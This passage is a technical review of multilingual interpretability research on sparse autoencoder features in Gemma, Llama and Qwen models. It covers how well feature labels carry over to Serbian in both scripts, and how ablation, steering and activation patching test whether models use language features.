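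The choice of texts on which the feature is inactive matters just as much. Suppose a feature fires only on the formal ending 습니다 and has the label "Korean text". If all 50 inactive texts are in English, the label gets a perfect detection score. If 25 of them are in casual Korean, the label also matches those 25, and its accuracy falls to 75%. Paulo and colleagues drew their passages from RedPajama-v2, which consists mainly of English and four other European languages, so their scores don't measure whether a label holds in Korean.

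### Checking labels on Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests labels on text in another language. For each of 300 sentences, Karne selected the features of Gemma 3 27B that fire on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in alphabet, language and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to something in their content.

The labels came from Neuronpedia and cover four layers. Claude Sonnet wrote the main set, and Gemini Flash Lite wrote a second set as a check. Another model then sorted the labels and discarded a third of the main set, mostly because those labels described spelling, formatting or particular tokens instead of content.

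If a label correctly names the content that a feature follows, the feature should also fire on the Serbian version of the sentence, in either alphabet. The miss rate is how often it does not. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all pairs of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$ that passed the selection, and let $F(s_c)$ be the set of features that fire on version $c$ of the sentence. Then

$$\text{MR}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,s)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,i \notin F(s_c)\,\big]$$

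Suppose only two features pass the selection, one on eight sentences and the other on two:

| Label | Pairs | Misses, Serbian Latin | Misses, Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "travel" | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "skiing" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The miss rate is 20% in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, which is 1.5 times as high. The "skiing" feature fails on every Cyrillic sentence, but it contributes only two pairs and so has little effect on the total. A moderate miss rate can therefore hide narrow features that fail completely.

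These are the results for Gemma 3 27B, with 95% confidence intervals for the ratio:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, average | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 21.5% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
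| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 30.1% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

At layer 53, features miss Serbian about four times as often as reworded English and about twice as often as Russian. Whether the Serbian is in Latin or Cyrillic script makes no clear difference at layer 16 but a substantial one at layer 53. Labels from Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same ratios. The gap between the alphabets also grew with depth in Gemma 3 1B and 12B. At the last layer tested in the 1B model, features missed more than half of the Serbian sentences.

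Most features in the 27-billion-parameter model still fire when the same content appears in Serbian. At layer 53 they fire on about 65% of the matching Cyrillic sentences and 4% of unrelated ones. At layer 16 they fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so many of the early features are not closely tied to the content. The features miss more Serbian sentences at deeper layers, and some of that increase may therefore come from a change in the kind of feature that passes the selection. That change can't explain the whole increase, because misses on reworded English fall over the same layers.

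The selection also biases the comparison with English and Russian against Serbian. A feature that responds to skiing in English and Russian but not in Serbian can enter the pool, whereas one that responds to it in English and Serbian but not in Russian cannot. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The ratio between the two Serbian alphabets is unaffected, because the selection used neither Serbian version. Repeating the test with Serbian in place of Russian would show how much of the difference between them comes from the selection.

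### What counts as a miss

Feature 4327 in layer 40 is labelled "Olympic athletes". It fires on a sentence about the visually impaired Polish skier Maciej Krezel in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Another feature in the same layer, labelled "diseases and conditions", fires on a sentence about infectious diseases in every version except Latin-script Serbian.

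"Silent" means only that the feature is inactive at the last token, which is usually a full stop. The "Olympic athletes" feature could fire on the Cyrillic word for "skier", stop firing before the end of the sentence and still count as a miss. The Cyrillic sentences also have more tokens, so the relevant words may be further from the end. Neuronpedia's activation examples can show firings on any token, so a fairer test of its labels would count a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the sentence.

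A miss does not always mean the label was wrong about Serbian, either. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. Someone reading the label would have no reason to expect the feature to fire on that sentence in any language.

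Multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 to correct for this would be a mistake, because the sentences on which the feature did fire in Serbian may lack the labelled concept just as often. If they do, the miss rate for sentences that contain the concept would be unchanged. Finding out would require inspecting those sentences in the same way. A second annotator would also help, since the author alone judged all 60 misses and could see which alphabet each one came from.

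The model may also represent the content with a different feature. If the "Olympic athletes" feature does not fire on a Cyrillic sentence, a more general feature for sport may fire instead. Karne raises this possibility but did not look for such replacements. A miss by one feature therefore does not show that the model failed to capture the sentence's meaning, though someone who monitors only that feature would still overlook the sentence.

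### The share of training data

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6–7% for Russian and 0.2–0.27% for Serbian. An estimated 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The miss rates, averaged over the four layers, rise in the same order: 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic.

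The difference between the Serbian alphabets is the best evidence for this explanation. Both versions of each sentence have the same words in the same order, so neither meaning nor translation quality can account for it. The difference appears in every group of topics, including science and travel, and when the Serbian text is a paraphrase.

But this is a correlation across four kinds of text, and the web figures are only a proxy for Gemma's training data. The rise in the miss rate also doesn't closely track the fall in the share of pages. From English to Russian, the share falls more than sixfold and the miss rate rises by 5 points. If the 70-to-30 estimate holds for the web, the share falls by just over half from Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic, yet the miss rate rises by 4 points. Croatian and Bosnian text, which resembles Serbian Latin, may explain some of this mismatch.

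Tokenization may also be a cause. Serbian in Latin letters shares word pieces with English, so a feature that depends on English tokens may carry over to it more easily, although Cyrillic Serbian has a similar advantage from Russian. The tokenizer also splits Cyrillic words into more pieces, possibly because there is less Cyrillic text.

To separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the alphabet, researchers could train two small models on otherwise identical data, one with 70% of its Serbian text in Latin letters and the other with 70% in Cyrillic. If the share of training data is responsible, the second model's features should miss Latin text more often than Cyrillic. If they still miss Cyrillic more often, something else must contribute.

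The results also cover only three languages, two of them closely related, and only Gemma models with labels from Neuronpedia. Korean is much less similar to English and Russian than Serbian is, so its miss rates could well be higher, but the Serbian rates can't be used to predict them.

### "Korean text", "English text" and searching by name

The Serbian miss rates do not apply directly to a label such as "Korean text", because Karne excluded labels that name a language. That label is evidence only that the strongest examples were mostly Korean. The feature may still have low sensitivity or, as in the base-rate example, low specificity.

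Labels are even less helpful for English features, because a model that reads 40 English examples tends to describe their topic, not their language. The labels of the two English style features, for example, omit the language. A label without a language is therefore weak evidence that a feature is shared across languages. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" may activate only on text about Olympic athletes in English and a few other languages.

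Finding features by searching their labels for the name of a language is risky. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched labels this way for Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language*. They first ran a language classifier on each feature's strongest examples and assigned the feature to the most common language. This rule could count a feature as German even if most of its examples were in other languages. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier also judged the whole passage, although the feature might fire on only one word in it.

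This gave them more features than they could use, so they searched Neuronpedia's labels for language names and chose one feature each for German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They found none for English, and their explanation is that nearly all features that aren't language-specific fire on English tokens. In a translation test, adding the chosen feature to the model's activations produced the intended language 77% of the time for Spanish but only 4% for Japanese, so features found by the same search can behave very differently. The low figure does not prove that the Japanese label is wrong, since a feature can detect a language without making the model write it.

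Searching the Llama 3.2 1B labels for "Korean" would return the Thai feature whose label mentions polite Japanese and Korean expressions, and searching for "Turkish" could miss the Turkish feature whose label is about Romance verb endings. A search for a language can also return features for a country, its food or its politics. Searching labels is an easy way to collect candidates, but their firing rates still need to be measured in several languages.

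### Proposed remedies

Karne proposes two changes to how labels are produced, but tested neither. One is to show the labelling model examples from several languages. These would have to be the strongest examples within each language, such as five from each of eight languages, because the 40 strongest overall could again all be in one language. This should improve labels like the one about Romance verb endings, since the labelling model would also see Turkish text that activates the feature.

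The closest available evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues, whose labels scored better on average when the examples covered more of the range of activation strengths. Mixing languages in the examples might have the same benefit, and the same risk of labels that are too broad. However, five Serbian examples of the "Olympic athletes" feature would not show how many Serbian sentences about athletes fail to activate it.

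The other proposal, a warning on features that fire inconsistently on equivalent texts, would address this. It needs only a parallel corpus and one run of the model, with no further calls to a labelling model. But a reliable warning would need more than ten sentences, because a feature that misses 10% of sentences in every language would still miss at least two of ten Serbian sentences about a quarter of the time. In the Serbian study, each feature passed the selection on fewer than four sentences on average, which is enough to compare languages across hundreds of features but far too few to judge a single feature.

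Some newer labelling systems at least record the language. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that forms a hypothesis about a feature, tests it and refines it. The agent is instructed to report whether the feature is specific to a language, such as English or French, or is cross-lingual. The reliability of that report depends on which texts the agent tries. If it tests a hypothesis about athletes only on English sentences, it can't tell whether the feature is specific to English or cross-lingual.

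## Testing a feature by changing the model's activations

Activation examples and firing rates can show that a direction in the model's activations accompanies Korean text, but not that the model uses it. Later layers might not depend on the direction and might get information about the language from elsewhere. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure how its predictions change. If removing the direction makes the model worse at predicting Korean, something later in the model depended on it. If adding the direction makes the model write Korean, the direction can influence the choice of language, at least at the strength tested.

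### Directional ablation

Directional ablation removes from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ its component along a feature's direction. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

If $\mathbf{x} = (1,\ 3)$ and $\hat{\mathbf{d}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.0$. Subtracting $3.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$ from $\mathbf{x}$ leaves $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$.

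Setting the feature to zero is a different intervention. It subtracts $f\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, where $f$ is the feature's strength, so it changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. Suppose a JumpReLU autoencoder has a threshold of 2.5 for this feature, uses the same direction in its encoder and has no biases:

| Token | $\mathbf{x}$ | Component along $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ | Feature strength | After setting the feature to zero | After directional ablation |
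|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| C | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 0 | (−2, 1) | (−1.76, 1.32) |

The feature is inactive on token B, but ablation still removes a component of 2.0. On token C the component is negative, so ablation moves the vector towards the feature's direction. Ablation therefore tests whether the model uses the direction, including on tokens that never appear among the feature's activation examples.

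Ablation also affects any other feature whose direction overlaps with $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. If the direction for recipes is $(0,\ 1)$, ablating $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ turns it into $(-0.48,\ 0.36)$, which has length 0.6. Some of the damage from removing a "Korean" direction could therefore come from weakening other features that overlap with it.

### Removing the top two features for a language

In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Deng and colleagues ablated the two features with the highest mean-difference scores for each language. They measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this loss, so a rise of 0.69 in the loss doubles the perplexity.

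Ablating a language's features raised the loss much more on text in that language than on text in other languages, and the gap varied greatly between layers. Wong and colleagues found the same selectivity in Llama 3.1 8B with features chosen by their random-token method, and the effects were generally larger in later layers. Ablating English features, however, changed the loss very little in most layers.

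In some layers, removing two French features together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but only on French text. Deng and colleagues call this synergy. Redundancy would produce the same pattern, because if later layers can detect French from either feature, removing one has little effect unless the other is removed too. A weak effect from removing a single feature is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

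The geometry could also contribute. If two directions overlap, removing the second can reintroduce a component along the first. For example, removing $(1,\ 0)$ from $(1,\ 3)$ gives $(0,\ 3)$, and removing $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ from that gives $(-1.44,\ 1.08)$. The component along $(1,\ 0)$, originally 1, is now −1.44 instead of 0. Subtracting the projection onto the plane that contains both directions avoids this.

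Ablating the French features hardly changed the loss on Japanese in any layer, but it raised the loss on Spanish considerably in some layers. Much of this increase comes from the six layers of Gemma 2 2B in which French and Spanish share a top-two feature. Calling such a feature French would be misleading, because the model appears to use its direction for both languages.

These experiments don't control for the size of the change to the activations. Activations on Korean text have a large component along a Korean feature's direction, while activations on other text have a small one, so ablating the feature changes the activations more on Korean text. That difference could explain some of the extra damage on Korean text. Subtracting a vector of the same length, but in an unrelated direction, from the same Korean activations would show how much damage a change of that size causes on its own.

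### Subtracting the same amount from every text

Andrylie and colleagues used an intervention that avoids this problem. They changed all the features of one language at once, in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B and at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, z_{\max}\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in the multilingual texts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one activates it. With $\alpha = -0.1$, a feature whose maximum is 16.7 loses 1.67 at every token in every language, whether or not it was active there.

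The table gives the perplexity of FLORES+ text before and after changing the Korean features, with $\alpha$ at −0.1 and 0.1:

| Text | Unchanged model | Korean features suppressed | Korean features activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 40.3 | 143.4 | 42.1 |
| Japanese | 32.7 | 35.1 | 55.1 |
| Thai | 16.1 | 16.8 | 23.5 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| English | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.5 |

Suppressing these directions multiplies perplexity on Korean text by 3.6 but raises it by at most about 7% on text in the other 14 languages. Since every text undergoes the same subtraction, this is good evidence that the model relies on these directions mainly for Korean. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages, at twice the strength, raises Korean perplexity only to 42.6.

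Activating the Korean features barely affects the model's predictions on Korean text but makes Japanese text much harder to predict, perhaps because the model assigns more probability to Korean words. The effect can be far larger for related languages. For example, activating the Portuguese features raised the perplexity of Spanish text by 322.5.

Results for other languages were less clear. Suppressing the Russian features raised perplexity by about 5% on both Russian and Korean text, although those features help to identify Russian. Suppressing the Hindi features roughly tripled perplexity on Hindi text, but also raised it by 45% on Turkish and 41% on Chinese. For English, the change in perplexity was only 0.8, perhaps because the filters miss narrower English features.

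Low perplexity on other languages does not guarantee that the model still works normally in them. Andrylie and colleagues also tested the model on XWinograd, a task in which it chooses which of two things a pronoun refers to, so guessing gives 50%. Suppressing the Japanese features in all layers with $\alpha = -0.2$ reduced Japanese accuracy from 60% to 52%, but English accuracy fell from 81% to 52%. Suppressing the French features left French accuracy unchanged. Suppressing the Japanese features only in layers 3–13 made almost no difference to accuracy in Japanese or English.

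A feature can therefore look language-specific when measured by perplexity, even though removing it lowers performance on a task in every language tested. XWinograd depends on small differences in probability between two similar sentences, so it may be more sensitive than perplexity, which averages over all tokens.

### Which neurons matter for generation

Verma and colleagues asked whether generation depends more on the parts of a model that respond to a language's surface form or on the parts that keep responding when that form changes. They intervened on single MLP neurons, so their results may not hold for autoencoder features.

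For neurons selected in the romanisation experiment, they replaced each neuron's activation on English text with its mean on Hindi, and the reverse. For neurons selected in the shuffling experiment, they set activations to zero. The numbers are perplexity after the change divided by perplexity before it, in Llama 3.2 1B:

| Neurons | Intervention | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in both native script and Latin letters | other language's mean | 0.95 | 1.05 |
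| Selected in native script only | other language's mean | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Selected in both normal and shuffled text | zero | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Selected in normal text only | zero | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06. Verma and colleagues conclude that neurons unaffected by changes in surface form matter most for generation. The shuffling results support this, especially in Hindi, but the romanisation results are evidence against it, because neurons tied to the native script had much larger effects than those that persisted after romanisation.

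The perplexity ratio of 0.31 reflects a switch to fluent English, which is easier for the model to predict, rather than an improvement in its Hindi. In Llama 3 8B, intervening on the corresponding Hindi neurons raised perplexity by a factor of 7.74. A change in perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without reading the model's output.

### Using features to decide where to steer

Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. The usual vector for switching from French to Japanese is the model's mean activation on Japanese text minus its mean activation on French text. Adding this vector at every token also disturbs text in other languages, and adding it in several layers can push the activations far from their normal range.

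Deng and colleagues used language-specific features to limit the damage. They added the vector only at tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. In one test, the model had to continue a text in a different language. The table gives the success rate for Korean, followed by the loss on text in languages other than the original one:

| Model | Vector at every token, one layer | Vector only where the features fire, three layers |
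|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.2%, loss 5.3 | 95.4%, loss 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0%, loss 4.6 | 93.6%, loss 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0%, loss 4.3 | 95.2%, loss 3.2 |

The feature-based method lowers the loss in all three models, but clearly raises the success rate only in Llama. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate for Chinese fell from 84.7% to 71.9%. The methods differ in the number of layers as well as the choice of tokens. In a separate test that tried to make the model misidentify a text's language, Deng and colleagues varied the number of layers for both methods. Adding layers improved the feature-based method and made the ordinary one worse.

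This is evidence that the features are useful detectors, but we can conclude little from it about whether the model uses their directions, because the vector that changes the output comes from the difference in mean activations. A separate language classifier that reliably marked the same tokens would work just as well.

### Steering with the features themselves

Andrylie and colleagues added the features' directions to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B while it generated text without a prompt. They made 100 attempts for each language at each strength $\alpha$. In their example, the unmodified model writes an English request for a Python program. With the German features at $\alpha = 0.4$ and the same random seed, it writes code with English commands that prints a German sentence. With the Chinese features at $\alpha = 0.3$, it writes a request that switches to Chinese partway through and then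 repeats itself.

Stronger steering produced the target language more often but also made the text less coherent. The measure of success is lenient. GPT-4.1 counted a change of language if the output contained a single meaningful word part from a language other than English, so a high count does not mean that the model wrote whole texts in the target language.

Wong and colleagues set a harder task. They asked Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming it, so the choice of language had to come from the steering. For each of 12 languages, not including Korean, they built a vector from the strongest of the selected features:

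$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j} \bar{f}_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\bar{f}_j$ is feature $j$'s mean activation on that language. They scaled $\mathbf{v}$ to length 1 and added it at a chosen layer, with a strength that they had tuned on separate data.

They scored each method by multiplying its accuracy in producing the intended language by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On average, their method scored higher than any other steering method they tested. It scored up to 4.7 times as high as the best other method that used text in only one language, and up to 2.7 points higher than the best other method overall.

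Multiplying language accuracy by BLEU lowers the score of a method that produces the right language but translates badly. The product can also hide the trade-off between the two measures, because 90% accuracy with a BLEU of 10 scores the same as 50% accuracy with a BLEU of 18. *Multilingual Steering by Design* found such a trade-off between its English-only and multilingual dictionaries, with one scoring higher on accuracy and the other on BLEU.

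Researchers can also steer a model without features. Wong and colleagues cite a benchmark, CLaS-Bench, on which using the difference between mean activations consistently beat more complex methods. Features have the advantage that researchers can inspect what they respond to. To find out whether a feature also steers better, researchers have to compare it with the difference in means.

### A switch to English that features fail to reproduce

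In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found a language signal in Gemma 3 4B that a single direction in activation space can change but that none of the feature sets they tested could reproduce. They took sentences that the model translates well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, and badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then used activation patching, copying the activation vector at the prompt's last token from the successful translation into the failing one, one layer at a time.

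A copied vector might carry the content of the sentence, the output language or both. To separate them, Qian and Scherrer also tested three vectors that contain nothing specific to the sentence being translated. They copied the vector from an unrelated sentence, copied the average vector over all successful translations, and added the difference between the average vectors for successful and failing translations.

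Before layer 15, none of these changes had much effect. Between layers 15 and 16, all four began to switch the output to English, by similar amounts. Similarity to the English reference translation, measured with chrF++ (which compares short sequences of characters and words), rose from 8.0 to 28.5 for the vector from the same sentence and from 6.7 to 29.4 for the average difference. The switch to English therefore behaves like one direction shared by all sentences. The sentence the vector came from did not begin to matter until layer 17.

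Qian and Scherrer then tried to produce the switch to English using features from a dictionary of about 262,000. After they checked activation examples by hand, three to seven features remained per layer. They removed features associated with the original language, added features associated with English, or did both. At the layer where the switch begins, these interventions left 0–5% of outputs in English, the same as with no intervention, while patching whole vectors or adding the average difference put 76–97% of outputs into English. Using a smaller dictionary, sets of up to 100 features, or four times the strength did not help.

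To see how much of the direction the features could represent, they calculated how well a weighted sum of 50 feature directions fits the average difference $\mathbf{r}$:

$$R^2_{50} = 1 - \frac{\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \lVert \mathbf{r} - X_{50}\boldsymbol{\beta} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}$$

The columns of $X_{50}$ are the 50 directions, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains their weights. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. The average score was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17, so the fit is worst at layer 15, where the switch to English begins. Using 100 features raised the score at layer 15 only to 0.54.

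The score of 0.48 is far above chance, since the model's vectors have 2,560 entries and 50 random directions would score about 0.02. The next test is to add the best-fitting sum $X_{50}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ itself to the activations. If it switches the output to English, the features can carry the signal and the earlier interventions used the wrong weights. If only the remainder, $\mathbf{r} - X_{50}\boldsymbol{\beta}$, switches it, the signal lies outside those features.

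At layer 16, Qian and Scherrer subtracted the features that were specific to individual sentences from the copied vector. The remaining vector switched the output to English at least as often as the full vector did, in all six pairs of translation directions they tested. From layer 17 onwards, the same subtraction made the translations worse. The dictionary can therefore separate sentence content from what switches the language, even though no small set of features produces the switch. The remaining vector includes the reconstruction error, so the switch may depend partly on something the dictionary doesn't represent.

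### A sparse distinction that doesn't change the output

For closely related languages, by contrast, no feature intervention at the last token changed the output language. This was true even though 50 features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91–95% of the average difference between translating into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, and into Swedish, and likewise between Ukrainian and Russian.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that a few dictionary features can represent a distinction without affecting the output when changed at that token. But copying the entire vector changed the language in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% without intervention, and a single feature could not reasonably do much better than the whole vector. The failed intervention therefore shows that the last token at that layer is a poor place to change the model's choice between related languages. The model may already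 have passed the relevant information through other tokens.

A more informative test would use a language pair where patching works and the target isn't English. When Qian and Scherrer patched translations into Khmer with vectors from translations into Chinese, up to 44% of the outputs switched to Chinese. Editing features for this pair would show whether the features can control a non-English language at a single token.

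### Reconstruction error as a limit

Changing features can only affect the part of an activation vector that the dictionary represents. Qian and Scherrer measure this part as $1 - \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert / \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert$. This differs from the explained variance used earlier because it does not square the lengths, so the last column gives approximate equivalents:

| Model | Reconstruction fidelity at the last token | Approximate explained variance |
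|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.99 or more |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45–0.73 | 0.70–0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26–0.55 | 0.45–0.80 |

In Qwen, whole-vector interventions produced English in 50–79% of outputs, while feature interventions produced it in almost none. The reason for this difference is unclear because the reconstruction was poor. In Llama, the researchers found no clearly language-specific features at the last token and did not attempt the test.

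Even with the Gemma figures, the features could miss part of the language signal. Suppose an activation vector has length 100, its reconstruction error has length 5, and the difference between two languages has length 10. The fidelity is 0.95, but if the error points along the language difference, the features miss half of that difference. Researchers should therefore compare the error with the difference they are studying as well as with the whole vector.

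Directional ablation isn't limited in the same way, because it acts on the model's original vector and needs only a direction. Low fidelity in the Llama dictionaries therefore doesn't invalidate the selective effects that Deng et al. and Wong et al. found with them.

### Why the successes and failures can both be right

The successful experiments changed activations throughout a text, and Andrylie and colleagues did so in every layer. Qian and Scherrer changed only one vector in one layer, before the model generated its first token. A single edit may be too weak even if the same edit works when repeated at every token.

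The last token of the prompts was also a colon after the name of the target language. Features that fire on French or Korean words might not be active there, which could explain why clear language features appeared in the Llama dictionaries on ordinary text but not in this test.

Their main failure also involves English, the language in which feature interventions have been least effective in other studies. Wong and colleagues steered the same Gemma model into 12 other languages. Testing both languages and both kinds of edit in one experiment would show whether the failure is due to English or to editing a single token.

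### What a success and a failure establish

If ablating a Korean feature raises the loss on Korean text, has little effect on other languages, and does more damage than an equally large change in an unrelated direction, we can reasonably conclude that the model uses some information along that direction when it processes Korean. That information could still be about the script rather than the language, because nearly all the test text is in Hangul. Serbian allows a better test because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin. Ablating a Serbian feature should raise the loss in both alphabets if the model uses the feature for the language, but mainly in one if it uses the feature for the script.

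Successful steering supports the claim that adding a feature's direction is enough to change the output language. It doesn't show that this is how the model normally determines its output language, especially if the added vector is much longer than any that occurs in ordinary text. The result is more relevant to normal behaviour if the steering strength is within the feature's normal range and the text remains coherent.

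An intervention that has no effect is informative only if a stronger one at the same tokens and layer changes the output. Before concluding that the model does not use a Korean feature, a researcher should replace the whole activation vector there with one from another run. If that changes the output, the researcher should then check whether the dictionary reconstructs the relevant difference and whether other Korean features compensate for the removed one. If removing those features too has no effect, the model probably doesn't depend on them at those tokens, though it may use them elsewhere.
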